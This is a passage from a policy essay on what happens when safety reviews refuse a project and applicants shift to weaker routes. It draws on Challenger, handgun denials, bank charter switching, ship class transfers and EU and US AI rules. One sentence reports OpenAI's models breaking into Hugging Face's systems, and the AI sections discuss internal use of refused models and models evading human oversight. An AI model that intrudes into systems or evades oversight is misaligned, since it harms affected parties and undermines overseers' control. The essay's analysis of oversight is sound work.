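In 1985, for example, engineers expected at most 0.070 inches of erosion on the main O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint. After a flight that April, the erosion measured 0.171 inches. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, which formally flags a problem as serious enough to justify not flying. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Like the overrides nurses used for bags of fluid, the waivers had become the usual way to proceed.

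Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody stopped this. Because of tight budgets and a crowded schedule, engineers and managers had come to treat compromises between cost and safety as ordinary work. Information was also lost on its way up NASA's pre-flight review, where day-long arguments at the lowest level were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top. A booster manager told her that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster, while eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences. Mulloy's late call to Aldrich, which was about parachutes and not O-rings, fits this pattern.

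The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described a similar drift that happens without formal decisions. In his model, everyday work moves within three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and staff push it away from overwork, so both push it towards accidents. People usually notice overspending and exhaustion early, but they may not see how close they are to an accident until one happens. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced this drift in a computer simulation, which shows that his assumptions lead to the behaviour he described, but not that real organisations work this way.

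Drift weakens a later refusal, because a reviewer who objects to an accepted risk seems to be changing the rules. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful launches under the old ones. But drift predicts accidents poorly. Vaughan found the words "acceptable risk" on the charts for other shuttle parts throughout the programme, and those parts did not cause the Challenger accident.

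### The commission's reading and Vaughan's

The Presidential Commission blamed bad communication and bad judgement. In its view, the officials who decided to launch would very probably not have done so if they had known all the facts, Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and Thiokol's managers gave way to a customer. NASA's history of Marshall, *Power to Explore*, says this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. Many people took it to mean that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

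Vaughan at first believed this too, and chose the case as an example of organisational misconduct. More than a year into her research, she examined three of the most controversial supposed rule violations and found that all three followed NASA's rules. The commission had taken Mulloy's waivers to mean that he ignored the launch constraint. She found that a constraint required an extra review under NASA's procedures, and that a waiver was the signed record of that review. She also found that 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference, and that the commission called the seven who opposed the launch to testify but none of those who favoured it. She concluded that the disaster came from conformity and was a mistake, not misconduct.

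Her account explains the years before the accident better than the commission's does, because the engineers who opposed this launch had helped to accept the earlier damage. It is less convincing about the rules. The Presidential Commission cited a specific requirement to tell the next level of management about launch constraints, which Marshall had not met, and her article does not address it. What happened that night is also hard to describe as conformity, because by Lund's account Thiokol usually had to prove that it was safe to fly. If everyone had followed that practice, the engineers' doubts would have been enough to stop the launch.

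When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets." His own conduct supports his objection, since he worked in the same culture as his managers and still argued against the launch until nobody would listen.

Vaughan had warned that replacing individual managers would not prevent another accident, because their successors would face the same pressures. The loss of Columbia seemed to prove her right, since NASA had grown used to foam from the fuel tank hitting the shuttle's wing, much as it had grown used to eroded O-rings before Challenger. A chapter of the CAIB report drew the same parallel, but it is not independent support for her theory because she largely wrote it herself, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

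The disagreement affects what a penalty can achieve. A larger penalty (F) may deter managers who knowingly trade safety for time, but those who have come to see the danger as normal have no reason to expect a penalty, because they do not think they are evading anything.

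## Whether refusal still reduces harm, and when a shift is justified

Refusing approval is often still useful even if some organisations will shift to a less-supervised route whatever the penalty. A refusal can reduce harm even when many applicants get round it, as long as the other route is not too much more dangerous.

A safety approval process can be worth having and still wrongly refuse a particular organisation, which may then have a good reason to use another route.

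### When a refusal reduces harm

Let p stand for displacement, the share of refused projects that reappear by a weaker route. Let h0 be the average harm to expect from a refused project if the gate had approved it, and hs the average harm to expect from a project that shifts. If the other applicants give up, each refused project causes p × hs of harm on average. Refusal therefore reduces harm when

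p × hs < h0.

Suppose a gate refuses 100 projects, each of which would have caused one unit of harm, and 30 of them shift.

| Situation | Projects that go ahead | Harm per project | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Gate, with hs = 2 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Gate, with hs = 4 | 30 | 4 | 120 |

When p is 0.3, refusals do more harm than good only if hs is more than 3.3 times h0. If hs is no higher than h0, refusals cannot increase harm, even if every applicant shifts.

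Moving to a less-supervised route can make a project more dangerous, because approval often brings conditions and inspections that route lacks. The move can also reduce the danger, for example if it keeps an AI model away from members of the public who would misuse it.

The applicants who shift are not a random sample, and this can change the answer. Suppose the 30 who shift were the most dangerous of the 100 from the start, and would each have caused two units of harm even with approval. If the weaker route doubles the danger of each project, they cause 30 × 4 = 120 units, which is worse than having no gate. An estimate based only on the route's doubling of danger would have been 60 units.

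Some of the other applicants repair their projects instead of giving up. If 40 of the remaining 70 do so and each repaired project causes 0.2 units of harm, the total in the middle row of the table rises from 60 to 68. That is still well below 100, and the public gets the benefit of 40 safer projects.

A gate also affects people who never apply because they expect a refusal. Suppose that 20 more projects of the kind the gate would have refused go straight to the weaker route, where each causes two units of harm. Total harm with the gate is then 60 + 40 = 100, against 120 without it. At 40 such projects the two totals are equal, and beyond that the gate increases harm. Each project that somebody drops for fear of a refusal prevents one unit of harm. None of these people appear in the gate's records, so its officials may have a poor idea of whether it works.

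The inequality leaves out any good the refused projects would have done. Reviewers who refused every project could easily satisfy the inequality, so satisfying it does not show that they have set the right standard.

Researchers do not seem to have measured p, h0 or hs for organisations that were refused a safety approval. The nearest studies are about people who tried to buy handguns, crime that moves when police or shopkeepers make it harder, and banks that change regulator.

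### People refused a handgun

Licensed gun dealers in the United States must have a buyer's record checked before selling a handgun, and the law bars some buyers, including convicted felons. A refused buyer can try a private seller instead. When researchers studied this route around 2000, private sellers in much of the country did not have to ask for identification, keep records or route the sale through anyone who could check the buyer.

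*Effectiveness of denial of handgun purchase* (Wright, Wintemute and Rivara, 1999) compared Californians whom the state had refused a handgun because of a felony conviction with Californians who had been arrested for a felony but not convicted, and had bought a handgun legally. After adjustment for earlier weapon and violence charges, the buyers were 21% more likely than the refused group to commit a later offence involving a gun (95% confidence interval 8% to 36%) and 24% more likely to commit a violent one (11% to 39%).

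If convicted felons are the more dangerous group, as one would expect, the comparison understates the benefit of the refusals. But people with convictions may differ from people with only arrests in other ways too, and adjusting for earlier charges can't account for all of them.

A 1991 change in California law allowed a closer comparison. The state began to refuse handguns to people with recent convictions for violent misdemeanours, which are less serious than felonies. *Effectiveness of Denial of Handgun Purchase by Violent Misdemeanants* (Wintemute, Wright and colleagues, 2002) compared 986 people aged 21 to 34 whom the state refused that year with 787 people with similar records who had bought handguns in the two years before. Within three years, police had arrested 20.1% of the refused group and 23.9% of the buyers for a new crime involving a gun or violence. After adjusting for age,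 sex and criminal record, the buyers' risk was 29% higher (4% to 60%). The groups did not clearly differ in arrests for other crimes, which is what one would expect if the gun itself mattered.

Nobody counted how many of the refused people got a gun elsewhere, so p is unknown. That matters less here because the arrest figures include any arrests of people who did. The study therefore measures the effect of refusal after any shifting, and by that measure refusal still helped.

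The study of refused buyers leaves out people who never applied. In a 1991 survey of state prisoners that Wintemute and colleagues cite, half of those who had bought their latest handgun from an illegal source said they had avoided shops because of the background check.

The benefit may be smaller than the headline figure. When the researchers counted repeat arrests as well as first ones, the buyers' extra risk fell to 12%, and the confidence interval included no difference. In 1991 California also began requiring almost all private sales to go through a licensed dealer, so the refused group may have found it harder to buy a gun another way than refused buyers in other states. Many sellers seem to have ignored that rule, since private sales made up an estimated 40% of gun transfers nationally but fewer than 10% of those in California's dealer records.

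*Simulating the bounds of plausibility*, a later study, simulated the effect of barring high-risk people from having guns. In its hypothetical population, the ban cut firearm homicides by 5% to 10% even with imperfect enforcement, but a cut of 20% or more required almost perfect enforcement. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and do not measure the effect of any real law.

Refused gun buyers are the closest of the comparisons to an organisation refused a safety approval, because they faced a formal refusal and had a second route with fewer checks. But the state refused these buyers for their past conduct, which a better application could not fix. A company can often fix the problems behind its refusal and reapply, so a larger share of companies than gun buyers may respond that way. Companies also have lawyers who can find a lawful second route, which could raise p.

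### Crime that moves elsewhere

Police and shopkeepers often try to prevent crime by making it harder to commit in a particular place, for example by adding security to a supermarket. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) examined 102 evaluations of such projects and concluded that displacement, where crime moves elsewhere, was the exception. The standard objection to these projects is that thieves will just go to another shop.

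According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for American police, the reviewers found displacement in 26% of the checks that the evaluations allowed. They found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the project's target, in 27%. In the 13 studies where they could compare the two, displacement to nearby places tended to be smaller than the direct gain.

The 0.26 figure is the share of checks that found some displacement, so using it as p in the formula would be a mistake. A check could count as finding displacement whether one burglary in ten had moved or nine in ten. Two reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the results as a general guide.

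Crime prevention is also a weak analogy for a safety gate, because the projects made crime inconvenient rather than refusing anyone permission. The explanation of when crime moves is more useful than the percentages. According to the guidance, offenders are more likely to move if they are strongly motivated, know of other targets and have suitable ones nearby. A casual shoplifter will rarely travel to a distant supermarket, but a career criminal may well. A company that has spent years on a product and knows the other regulators in its field is more like the career criminal in this respect, so displacement among refused organisations is probably higher than in these projects.

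Researchers also miss some displacement, because offenders may move to a place that provides no data. Studies of organisations probably have the same gap, since an evaluation of one country's approval process will rarely include harm in another.

Crime may fall outside the target area because offenders overestimate how far a project reaches and hold back elsewhere. Similarly, companies that hear of a competitor's refusal may improve their plans before they apply, and the formula does not count this as a benefit of the gate.

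### Banks that change regulator

American commercial banks can choose their regulator by choosing a charter. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). One with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Examiners rate each bank's safety from 1 to 5. Banks rated 1 or 2 are considered fundamentally sound, while those rated 3 or worse face more frequent examinations and possibly formal demands.

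In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, Rezende (2014) studied examinations of fairly small banks between 1993 and 2012. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that stayed got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two-thirds of those that moved to a state regulator. Banks that moved in the other direction also did better.

This alone does not show leniency, because regulators are supposed to admit only sound banks, and a bank may move to a regulator that understands its business better. Rezende therefore used differences in fees, which can give a bank a reason to move that is unrelated to its safety. Regulators charge banks partly by size, and the fees jump at certain thresholds, such as $50 million in assets in New York. By this method, a typical national bank's chance of a rating of 3 or worse fell from 12% to almost zero after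 a move, and a typical state bank's fell from 14% to almost zero.

The "almost zero" estimate is the least certain part. In a simpler model, the estimated falls were from 12% to 5% and from 13% to 4%, and Rezende found that most of the gap between the two sets of estimates came from the mathematical form of the second model, not from the fees. The direction of the effect is more certain, because later bank failures are consistent with it. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had changed charter in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012. In a fuller comparison of equally rated banks, 0.74% of recent movers failed each year, compared with 0.27% of the rest. Rezende does not claim that moving caused the failures. More likely, the movers had better ratings than they deserved.

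Each regulator seems to have been more lenient with newcomers than with the banks it already supervised, though not always on purpose. Ratings improved for banks moving in either direction, so one regulator being softer than the other can't be the whole explanation. Before Silverton Bank moved to the OCC in 2007, the agency's examiners found "significant weaknesses" but left its old rating of 2 in place. They first examined it fully ten months after the move and gave it a 5. It failed in 2009. An OCC official said the examiners who assessed Vineyard Bank before its move had not known of some steps its previous regulators had taken to deal with its problems.

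Of these cases, Colonial Bank comes closest to a shift after a refusal. In 2008 the bank moved to a state charter while the OCC was preparing to lower its rating, and the OCC believed its own findings had prompted the move. Colonial failed the next year. The lower rating was still pending when the bank moved, so the case did not involve a refusal.

Most of the other banks had not been refused anything either, and they moved lawfully to an authority that was supposed to apply the same standards. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how many refused applicants shift. It does suggest that reviewers on a new route may look less closely, even if the rules are the same and the new authority is competent.

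### Competition between regulators

Some people defend banks' freedom to choose their regulator. Rezende himself grants that this choice may help banks find a regulator that suits them, and that competition between regulators may lighten the burden on banks and make regulation more flexible. In an article from the Richmond Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, the law professor Arthur Wilmarth explains why small banks have moved to state regulators. He says that as a small bank, you are "more likely to get your phone call answered" by a state regulator than by the OCC.

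The argument applies to safety gates too. Officials who approve something dangerous may face an inquiry, whereas few people notice when they refuse something harmless. If applicants have nowhere else to go, officials can become slow and too cautious with little consequence for themselves. A second authority gives good projects another chance, and its results may show that the first was wrong.

An authority that gains from attracting applicants has a reason to be lenient. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and most state banking departments charge fees to the banks they supervise, so they lose that income when a bank moves to another regulator. In 1974 Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, complained that regulators were "sometimes played off against one another".

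*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares regulators' strictness more cleanly. State and federal examiners alternate at the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the banks can't choose their examiner. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, though both applied the same rules. The stricter examiners aren't always right, but a bank that could choose would clearly prefer a state examiner.

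Competition may also affect applicants that stay. Rezende points out that a regulator worried about losing banks might lower its standards for all of them. Reviewers at a safety gate could likewise approve projects they ought to refuse, to keep the applicants from leaving. Displacement would then look low because few applicants would need to move, but the harm would come from projects the gate had approved.

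Competition between authorities is useful if they compete on speed, clear instructions and knowledge of the technology, but harmful if they compete by asking fewer questions about danger. Outsiders find the two hard to tell apart, because both produce quick approvals and satisfied applicants. The evidence from banking is a good reason to suspect that authorities are asking fewer questions, at least until somebody compares what they examined.

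### The argument against shifting

Even if a gate reduces harm overall, an applicant may feel that its own case is different. The moral argument against shifting runs as follows:

1. Reviewers at the gate identified a serious risk.
2. The activity still carries that risk.
3. Nobody on the new route examines the risk as closely.
4. Other people would bear the risk, and they have not agreed to it.
5. It is wrong to impose a serious risk on people without their consent after reviewers have rejected it and before anyone else has examined it properly.
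6. So shifting is wrong.

The fifth step needs the word "serious" because every driver imposes a small risk on strangers without asking them. The second and third steps follow from the definition of a shift, so an applicant who disputes either is in effect denying that it has shifted.

Consent rarely justifies a shift to a less-supervised route. People can agree to a risk only if they know about it, including that reviewers refused to accept it. OpenAI's employees might agree to work with a model that the company has judged unfit for the public, but Hugging Face had no chance to agree to the risk before OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

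If the reviewers were wrong and the activity is safe, the argument's first step is false and the argument fails. But the applicant can't be sure of this and has a strong interest in believing it. Suppose reviewers refuse 100 projects and are mistaken about 20. All 20 of those applicants sincerely think the reviewers were wrong, and so do half of the other 80. If all of them shift, 60 projects go ahead, and 40 of those are dangerous. A sincere belief that the reviewers made a mistake is therefore weak grounds for shifting, but it is a good reason to appeal, as the FBI could have done when it disagreed with the surveillance court.

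**Incomplete applications.** Reviewers sometimes refuse an application because it is incomplete, without finding that the activity is unsafe. How much this weakens the argument depends on what is missing. If the applicant forgot a signature, nobody has identified a risk, but the applicant can sign the form and has no need to shift. If the reviewers asked for an accident analysis, as they did with Oklo, they have identified a gap in what is known about the danger. Shifting to another route leaves that gap unless somebody there also asks for the analysis.

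Congress had barred American officials from considering Zhang's application, so they turned him away without assessing its risks. Their refusal is therefore not evidence that his plan was dangerous. It would still be unacceptable to go ahead with no examination, because the lack of an official review doesn't make the people who bear the risk any safer. The applicant owes them a proper review by someone able to carry it out. An argument about risk can't settle whether the applicant must also respect the ban, because that is a question about obeying the law.

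**A competent second authority.** If officials elsewhere examine the same risk just as closely and accept it, the third step is false, and the move is not a shift. An applicant can abuse this by asking one authority after another. If each authority wrongly approves a dangerous project one time in ten, and their errors are independent, an applicant that tries five has a 41% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.9⁵). Later authorities can guard against this if they know about the earlier refusals and the reasons for them. Otherwise, even careful officials may approve a project only because the applicant tried enough authorities.

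The fifth step fails in an emergency, because waiting also carries a serious risk. When a patient is bleeding heavily, a nurse is justified in going ahead without a pharmacist's check if the expected harm from waiting is greater than the extra harm expected from skipping the check. If waiting carries a 5% chance of death and skipping the check adds 0.1%, going ahead is clearly justified. The patient who bears the added risk also gets the benefit, which is rarely true when a company shifts to a less-supervised route.

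By the same reasoning, the excuse covers only the emergency itself, and somebody should review the decision afterwards. A launch date or a competitor's new product does not qualify, since waiting mainly harms the organisation. The FBI claimed urgency in many of its exigent letters when there was none, so the applicant's word that a matter is urgent isn't enough.

### Whether the new route answers the reason for the refusal

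Except in emergencies, a move in any of these cases is easiest to defend if somebody on the new route knows why the reviewers refused and addresses that reason. They might find that the reason no longer applies, that it was mistaken, or that new evidence has resolved it. General care on the new route is not enough if nobody addresses the reason for the refusal.

| Case | Reason to be answered | Whether the new route answered it |
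|---|---|---|
| Uber in Arizona | No outsider had checked its precautions for testing | No, because Arizona did not ask about them |
| The FBI's national security letters | Thin facts, and a possible breach of the First Amendment | No, because the FBI used the same facts and did not recheck |
| Quincy's protein shake | Inadequate evidence that apoaequorin was safe | Only in the company's own opinion |
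| Oklo's Aurora | Gaps in the analysis of accidents | Possibly, if the Department of Energy's reviewers make sure that Oklo has filled them |
| Zhang's procedure | None that concerned his own plan | There was nothing to answer, but the procedure still needed a first review |

The test also connects the moral question to the calculation of harm. If reviewers on the new route deal with the danger that led to the refusal, the average harm, hs, should fall, perhaps far below h0. If nobody deals with it, hs is unlikely to fall unless the new route happens to limit the project in some other way.

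The applicant should not decide whether it has passed. The decision is more credible if it comes from someone who has read the refusal, does not depend on the applicant and is free to refuse again. An applicant confident of its case has little to lose by sending that person the refusal letter.

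## How shifting is prevented

In shipping, banking and medical devices, rules already require someone to tell the next reviewer about an earlier refusal or an unresolved problem. This blocks the simplest kind of shift, in which an applicant takes the same plan to people who have not heard the objection. It does not stop an applicant from avoiding the next reviewer altogether by renaming the activity, keeping it in-house or declaring an emergency. Those moves need other remedies, as do slow reviews, which drive applicants away, and breaches that nobody notices. There is little published evidence on whether any of these remedies works, and much of the case for them rests on how well they fit past failures.

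### Making the refusal follow the applicant

Classification societies earn fees from the owners whose ships they inspect. An owner facing an expensive repair may be tempted to move to a society that has not asked for it. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) has a procedure to prevent this. In IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), a move works as follows:

1. The owner applies to the new society in writing and authorises it to obtain the ship's record from the old one.
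2. The new society notifies the old one within two working days. The old one then has two working days to send a full list of overdue surveys and of "conditions of class", which are repairs or checks it has ordered by a set date.
3. One of the two societies clears everything overdue before the new one issues an interim certificate, the first document that lets the ship trade. For a ship under 15 years old, the new society may do this. For an older ship, only the old society may.
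4. The new society gives the country where the ship is registered three working days to add instructions.
5. Within a month of issuing the interim certificate, the new society tells the old one what it did about each overdue item, and when and where.

The old society must also hand over its survey records, including measurements of how thin the steel has become. If it has clear grounds to think the new society broke the procedure, it must raise the matter.

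The age rule does most of the work. The owner of an old ship gains little by leaving, because the society that found the fault still decides when it is fixed. With a younger ship, the new society makes that decision just as it is gaining a customer. Liberia, which runs one of the world's largest ship registries, does not accept the distinction. LISCR's *Technical Letter 2025-01* (2025), from the company that manages the registry, requires the old society to complete all overdue surveys and close all conditions of class whatever the ship's age. (IACS revised its procedure in November 2024. Liberia's letter is later and still lists its own rule as an exception to the procedure, so the age distinction seems to have survived.)

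The procedure has two gaps. If the old society does not answer within three working days, the new one may rely on records supplied by the owner, who has a reason to leave things out. The new society must withdraw the certificate if late information reveals an overdue item and nobody deals with it at the next port, but the ship may have made a voyage by then. The second gap is that the procedure binds only societies that submit to a common quality audit, so an owner can still move to one that does not.

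Rezende points out that a sound American bank can move to another regulator without its current regulator's permission. But Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, bars a bank from switching between a state and a national charter while it is under a formal enforcement order or a written agreement with its regulator about a significant problem. An enforcement order is similar to a refused application, because examiners have looked at what the bank does and told it to change.

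The law allows an exception, which the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and CSBS's *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012) explains. The new regulator must write a plan for dealing with the bank's problem that lists the requirements it will keep and explains any it will drop. If the old regulator objects within 30 days, the ban stays in place. Otherwise the bank may move, but it keeps its old safety rating and the new regulator must carry out the plan. The agencies expected exceptions to be rare, and generally limited to banks that had already dealt with most of the problem or had new owners or managers.

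Section 612 also addresses banks that switch regulators just before a decision, as Colonial did in 2008. The old regulator must tell the new one about any investigation likely to lead to an order soon and share the evidence, but the new regulator can still admit the bank.

Preventing shifting depends heavily on the old regulator, as a 2026 case shows. United Texas Bank, in Dallas, had been under a joint order from the Federal Reserve and the Texas Department of Banking since August 2024 because of weak controls against money laundering. In November 2025 it applied to become a national bank. The OCC sent its plan to both authorities, and neither objected. The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1375* (2026), dated 15 May, approved the move on condition that the bank accept a new order with "substantively similar" terms within three business days of converting. Before converting, the bank also had to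 write standard agreements with its foreign client banks, requiring them to disclose any other banks they acted for. The bank had converted by mid-June, according to Bankers Digest's *Regulatory Actions* (2026).

In *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) dissented from the Federal Reserve's decision not to object to the conversion. He thought exceptions needed compelling reasons and that the bank had offered none. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sent a letter, published by the committee (2026), asking the OCC to revoke the bank's charter. She wrote that the OCC's new order appeared to drop the old order's separate requirements on corporate governance, including who could sit on the bank's board. However, American Banker's *Warren presses OCC to revoke United Texas Bank charter* lists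 board oversight among the requirements the OCC carried forward. Both could be right if the OCC kept the directors' duty to oversee compliance but dropped the rules about who could be a director.

Unlike in Colonial's case, United Texas Bank's new regulator, the OCC, was told of the earlier objection. The OCC knew exactly what was wrong, and its condition on foreign client banks dealt with part of the problem. But the bank did not have to finish its repairs before switching, and the Federal Reserve chose not to use its 30-day veto. One case can't show whether section 612 works in general, and Rezende's data end in 2012, which is too early to tell.

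In the European Union, independent testing organisations called notified bodies certify medical devices. The Council of the EU counts 51 for most devices, so a manufacturer refused by one can try many others. Article 53 of the Medical Device Regulation, as reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, forbids a manufacturer to apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. The manufacturer must also declare any earlier refusal and any application it withdrew before a decision. The notified body must tell all the others about such a withdrawal. American food law has no equivalent for withdrawn GRAS (generally recognised as safe) notices.

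The EU's AI Act copies only part of this. *Article 45* requires a notified body to tell all the others when it refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate. It must also pass on relevant information about negative results to bodies that assess similar systems. Article 45 does not cover applications that the company itself withdraws. *Annex 7* does require the company to declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. That declaration might reveal a recently withdrawn application, depending on how strictly the bodies read the requirement.

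| Scheme | What the next reviewer learns | Who must tell it | Can the first reviewer block the move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Overdue surveys and repairs | The old society | Partly, if the ship is 15 or older |
| US banks | Enforcement orders, and investigations likely to lead to one | The old regulator | Yes, by objecting within 30 days |
| EU medical devices | Refusals and withdrawn applications | The manufacturer, and for withdrawals also the earlier body | No |
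| EU high-risk AI | Refused, suspended or withdrawn certificates | The body that made the decision | No |

The AI Act's rule has applied since 2 August 2026, but there are almost no cases for it to cover yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed the requirements that notified bodies would check. In the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), these requirements start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then the rule will apply narrowly, because the Act lets developers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, including hiring, so there will be no refusal by a notified body. General-purpose models like GPT-6 Astra do not need certificates from notified bodies.

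The main argument against such schemes is that mistaken refusals also affect later applications. If every later reviewer defers to the first, a good project that was wrongly refused once never gets a fair hearing. One possible answer is the bank rule, which lets the new regulator drop a requirement if it explains why. Reviewers elsewhere could likewise read the earlier objection and either adopt it or give written reasons for disagreeing.

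Each of these schemes also covers only one profession or one legal system, so none would have required California to send a file to Arizona, or Arizona to read it.

### Covering the activity under any name and at any stage

Some applicants escape a refusal by changing what they call the activity. After the FDA objected to Quincy's jellyfish protein as a supplement, the company put it in a shake as an ordinary food. A developer whose AI model is refused release can keep using it as an internal tool. Telling other reviewers about the refusal would not prevent the shift in either case, because the new category has no reviewer.

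Rule drafters prevent shifting by basing the rule on what could cause the harm. They define the activity by what it does, list every stage at which it could hurt someone, and impose the duty at the earliest one. They then write narrow exemptions for work that needs them, such as testing and repair. The FDA's 2026 proposed rule would only partly prevent shifting, because it would make food companies report an ingredient but still let them approve it themselves.

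Internal use is the hardest stage to cover for AI models. Three sets of rules now deal with it. California's SB 53 applies to the largest AI developers, and New York's RAISE Act, as finally amended, follows it closely. The third is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
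|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; voluntary |
| Duty on internal use | Publish how the company manages catastrophic risks from it | Much the same | Develop, release or use a model only if the company judges the risks acceptable |
| Who hears about the risks | California's emergency services office, in regular summaries | A new office in the state's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office, mainly through a report when a model goes on the market |
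| Who decides whether internal use is safe enough | The company | The company | The company |

SB 53 gives officials the most regular information about internal use. A large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Its published safety framework must also cover the danger that a model evades human oversight. But the law sets no level of risk at which internal use must stop. The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough they are.

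The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further. It banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for developing and evaluating models. The governor's amendments removed the ban. With the ban in place, a company that refused to release a model because it considered the model too dangerous would have found it much harder to justify giving it to its own engineers.

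The European code has the strongest wording, because a signatory promises not to use a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. But the signatory itself judges the risks, so it still approves its own internal use. The AI Office can demand changes to a model or restrict its sale in Europe, but it is doubtful that the office could stop a company from running a model on its own computers in California, and no case has tested this.

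Rules can also prevent shifting by limiting which products can be labelled as research. The AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The word "sole" should stop a company from offering a model to thousands of ordinary customers and calling it research. A looser exemption would let AI companies use the label "research preview" to avoid review, much as US food companies can use "generally recognized as safe" to avoid premarket approval.

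Broad rules can block the people trying to fix a refused model, so an exemption for repair is necessary. The exemption needs strict limits, because otherwise staff across the company are likely to label their other uses of the model as repair.

### Keeping overrides rare

Hospitals, the FBI and NASA all had ways past a gate that began as exceptions and ended up as routine. Abolishing them would harm people in real emergencies. A well-designed override keeps the exception and makes it hard to use for anything else:

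1. Somebody decides in advance which emergencies qualify and who may declare one.
2. Each use covers as little as possible, such as one patient, one customer or a few days.
3. The person using the override records the reason at the time.
4. Somebody counts the uses by team and by cause.
5. A person who took no part in the decision reviews it soon afterwards and can stop the activity.

Article 46 of the EU AI Act contains an override, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) lists as a "derogation for exceptional cases". For reasons such as public security or the protection of life, a national authority may allow a high-risk system into use for a limited time before its assessment is complete. In an urgent case, police and civil protection agencies may start using a system without permission, but they must request permission during the use or without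 undue delay afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced.

That last requirement removes the benefit of claiming a false emergency. The FBI's exigent letters had no such requirement. If the FBI had been required to delete records whenever the promised subpoena failed to arrive, agents would have had much less reason to claim urgency.

Counting overrides takes little effort and can be informative. A manager at Vanderbilt who saw 20 overrides for one patient in three days would have known that they could not all be emergencies, and would have had to find out whether the staff were careless or the cabinet was not working properly. If the cause is torn labels, as it sometimes was with the barcode scanners, the hospital needs to buy better labels rather than discipline its nurses.

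Having an independent reviewer matters more than simply having a review. The waivers issued by Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager at Marshall Space Flight Center, before the Challenger launch followed the agency's review procedure, but the managers who signed them were also responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly. A limit on consecutive waivers would also have helped. If the third in a row had automatically sent the O-ring problem to someone above Marshall, Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, might have heard about it well before January 1986.

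Regulators have approved only a few exceptions under section 612 since 2010, according to Warren's letter criticising the latest one. With so few cases, the OCC can publish a decision on each and a Federal Reserve governor can dissent in public. Hardly anyone would read these decisions and dissents if regulators granted 50 exceptions a year.

Strict limits can also drive people to methods that leave no record, such as keeping spare doses in a drawer. A sharp fall in overrides after limits are tightened is therefore not necessarily an improvement, and the reviewer should check whether the delays that caused the overrides have also gone.

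### Improving the gate

An applicant that can get a quick, clear answer has less reason to seek a less-supervised route. In the penalty calculation, waiting was the largest cost a company avoided by shifting. A safety gate can shorten the wait without lowering its standards.

Giving written reasons for a refusal is the easiest improvement to make, because they tell the applicant what to fix. The AI Act requires a notified body that refuses a certificate to give detailed reasons. The other remedies also depend on written reasons, since a later reviewer can't check whether an applicant has met an objection that nobody wrote down. Reasons don't guarantee that the applicant will stay with the same regulator. Oklo had a list of gaps from the NRC and still took Aurora to the Department of Energy first.

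Time limits are harder to get right because somebody has to decide what happens when they run out. In the transfer procedure for ships, the new society can rely on the owner's records if the old one does not respond. Under section 612, an old regulator that has not objected after 30 days can no longer stop the move. Both rules favour the applicant when the old supervisor is silent, which is reasonable if the usual reason is indifference. A reviewer of dangerous technology may well be silent because the case is difficult. A safer rule would send late cases to a more senior reviewer, who would also have a short deadline.

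Deadlines also achieve little if there are too few reviewers. When the EU's stricter rules for medical devices took effect in 2021, few notified bodies were ready to certify devices under them. The Council of the EU describes bottlenecks in certification and a risk that critical devices would disappear from the market. Legislators responded by extending the transition period, which kept a less-supervised route open. Manufacturers could legally go on selling many older devices under certificates from the previous, more lenient system.

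An applicant that thinks the reviewers are wrong can appeal instead of shifting to a less-supervised route. The AI Act requires an appeal procedure for notified bodies' decisions. For an appeal to be a realistic alternative to shifting, it has to be reasonably fast and go to people who did not make the original decision. Swarm's satellites were due to launch a month after the refusal, so even a fairly quick appeal might have come too late.

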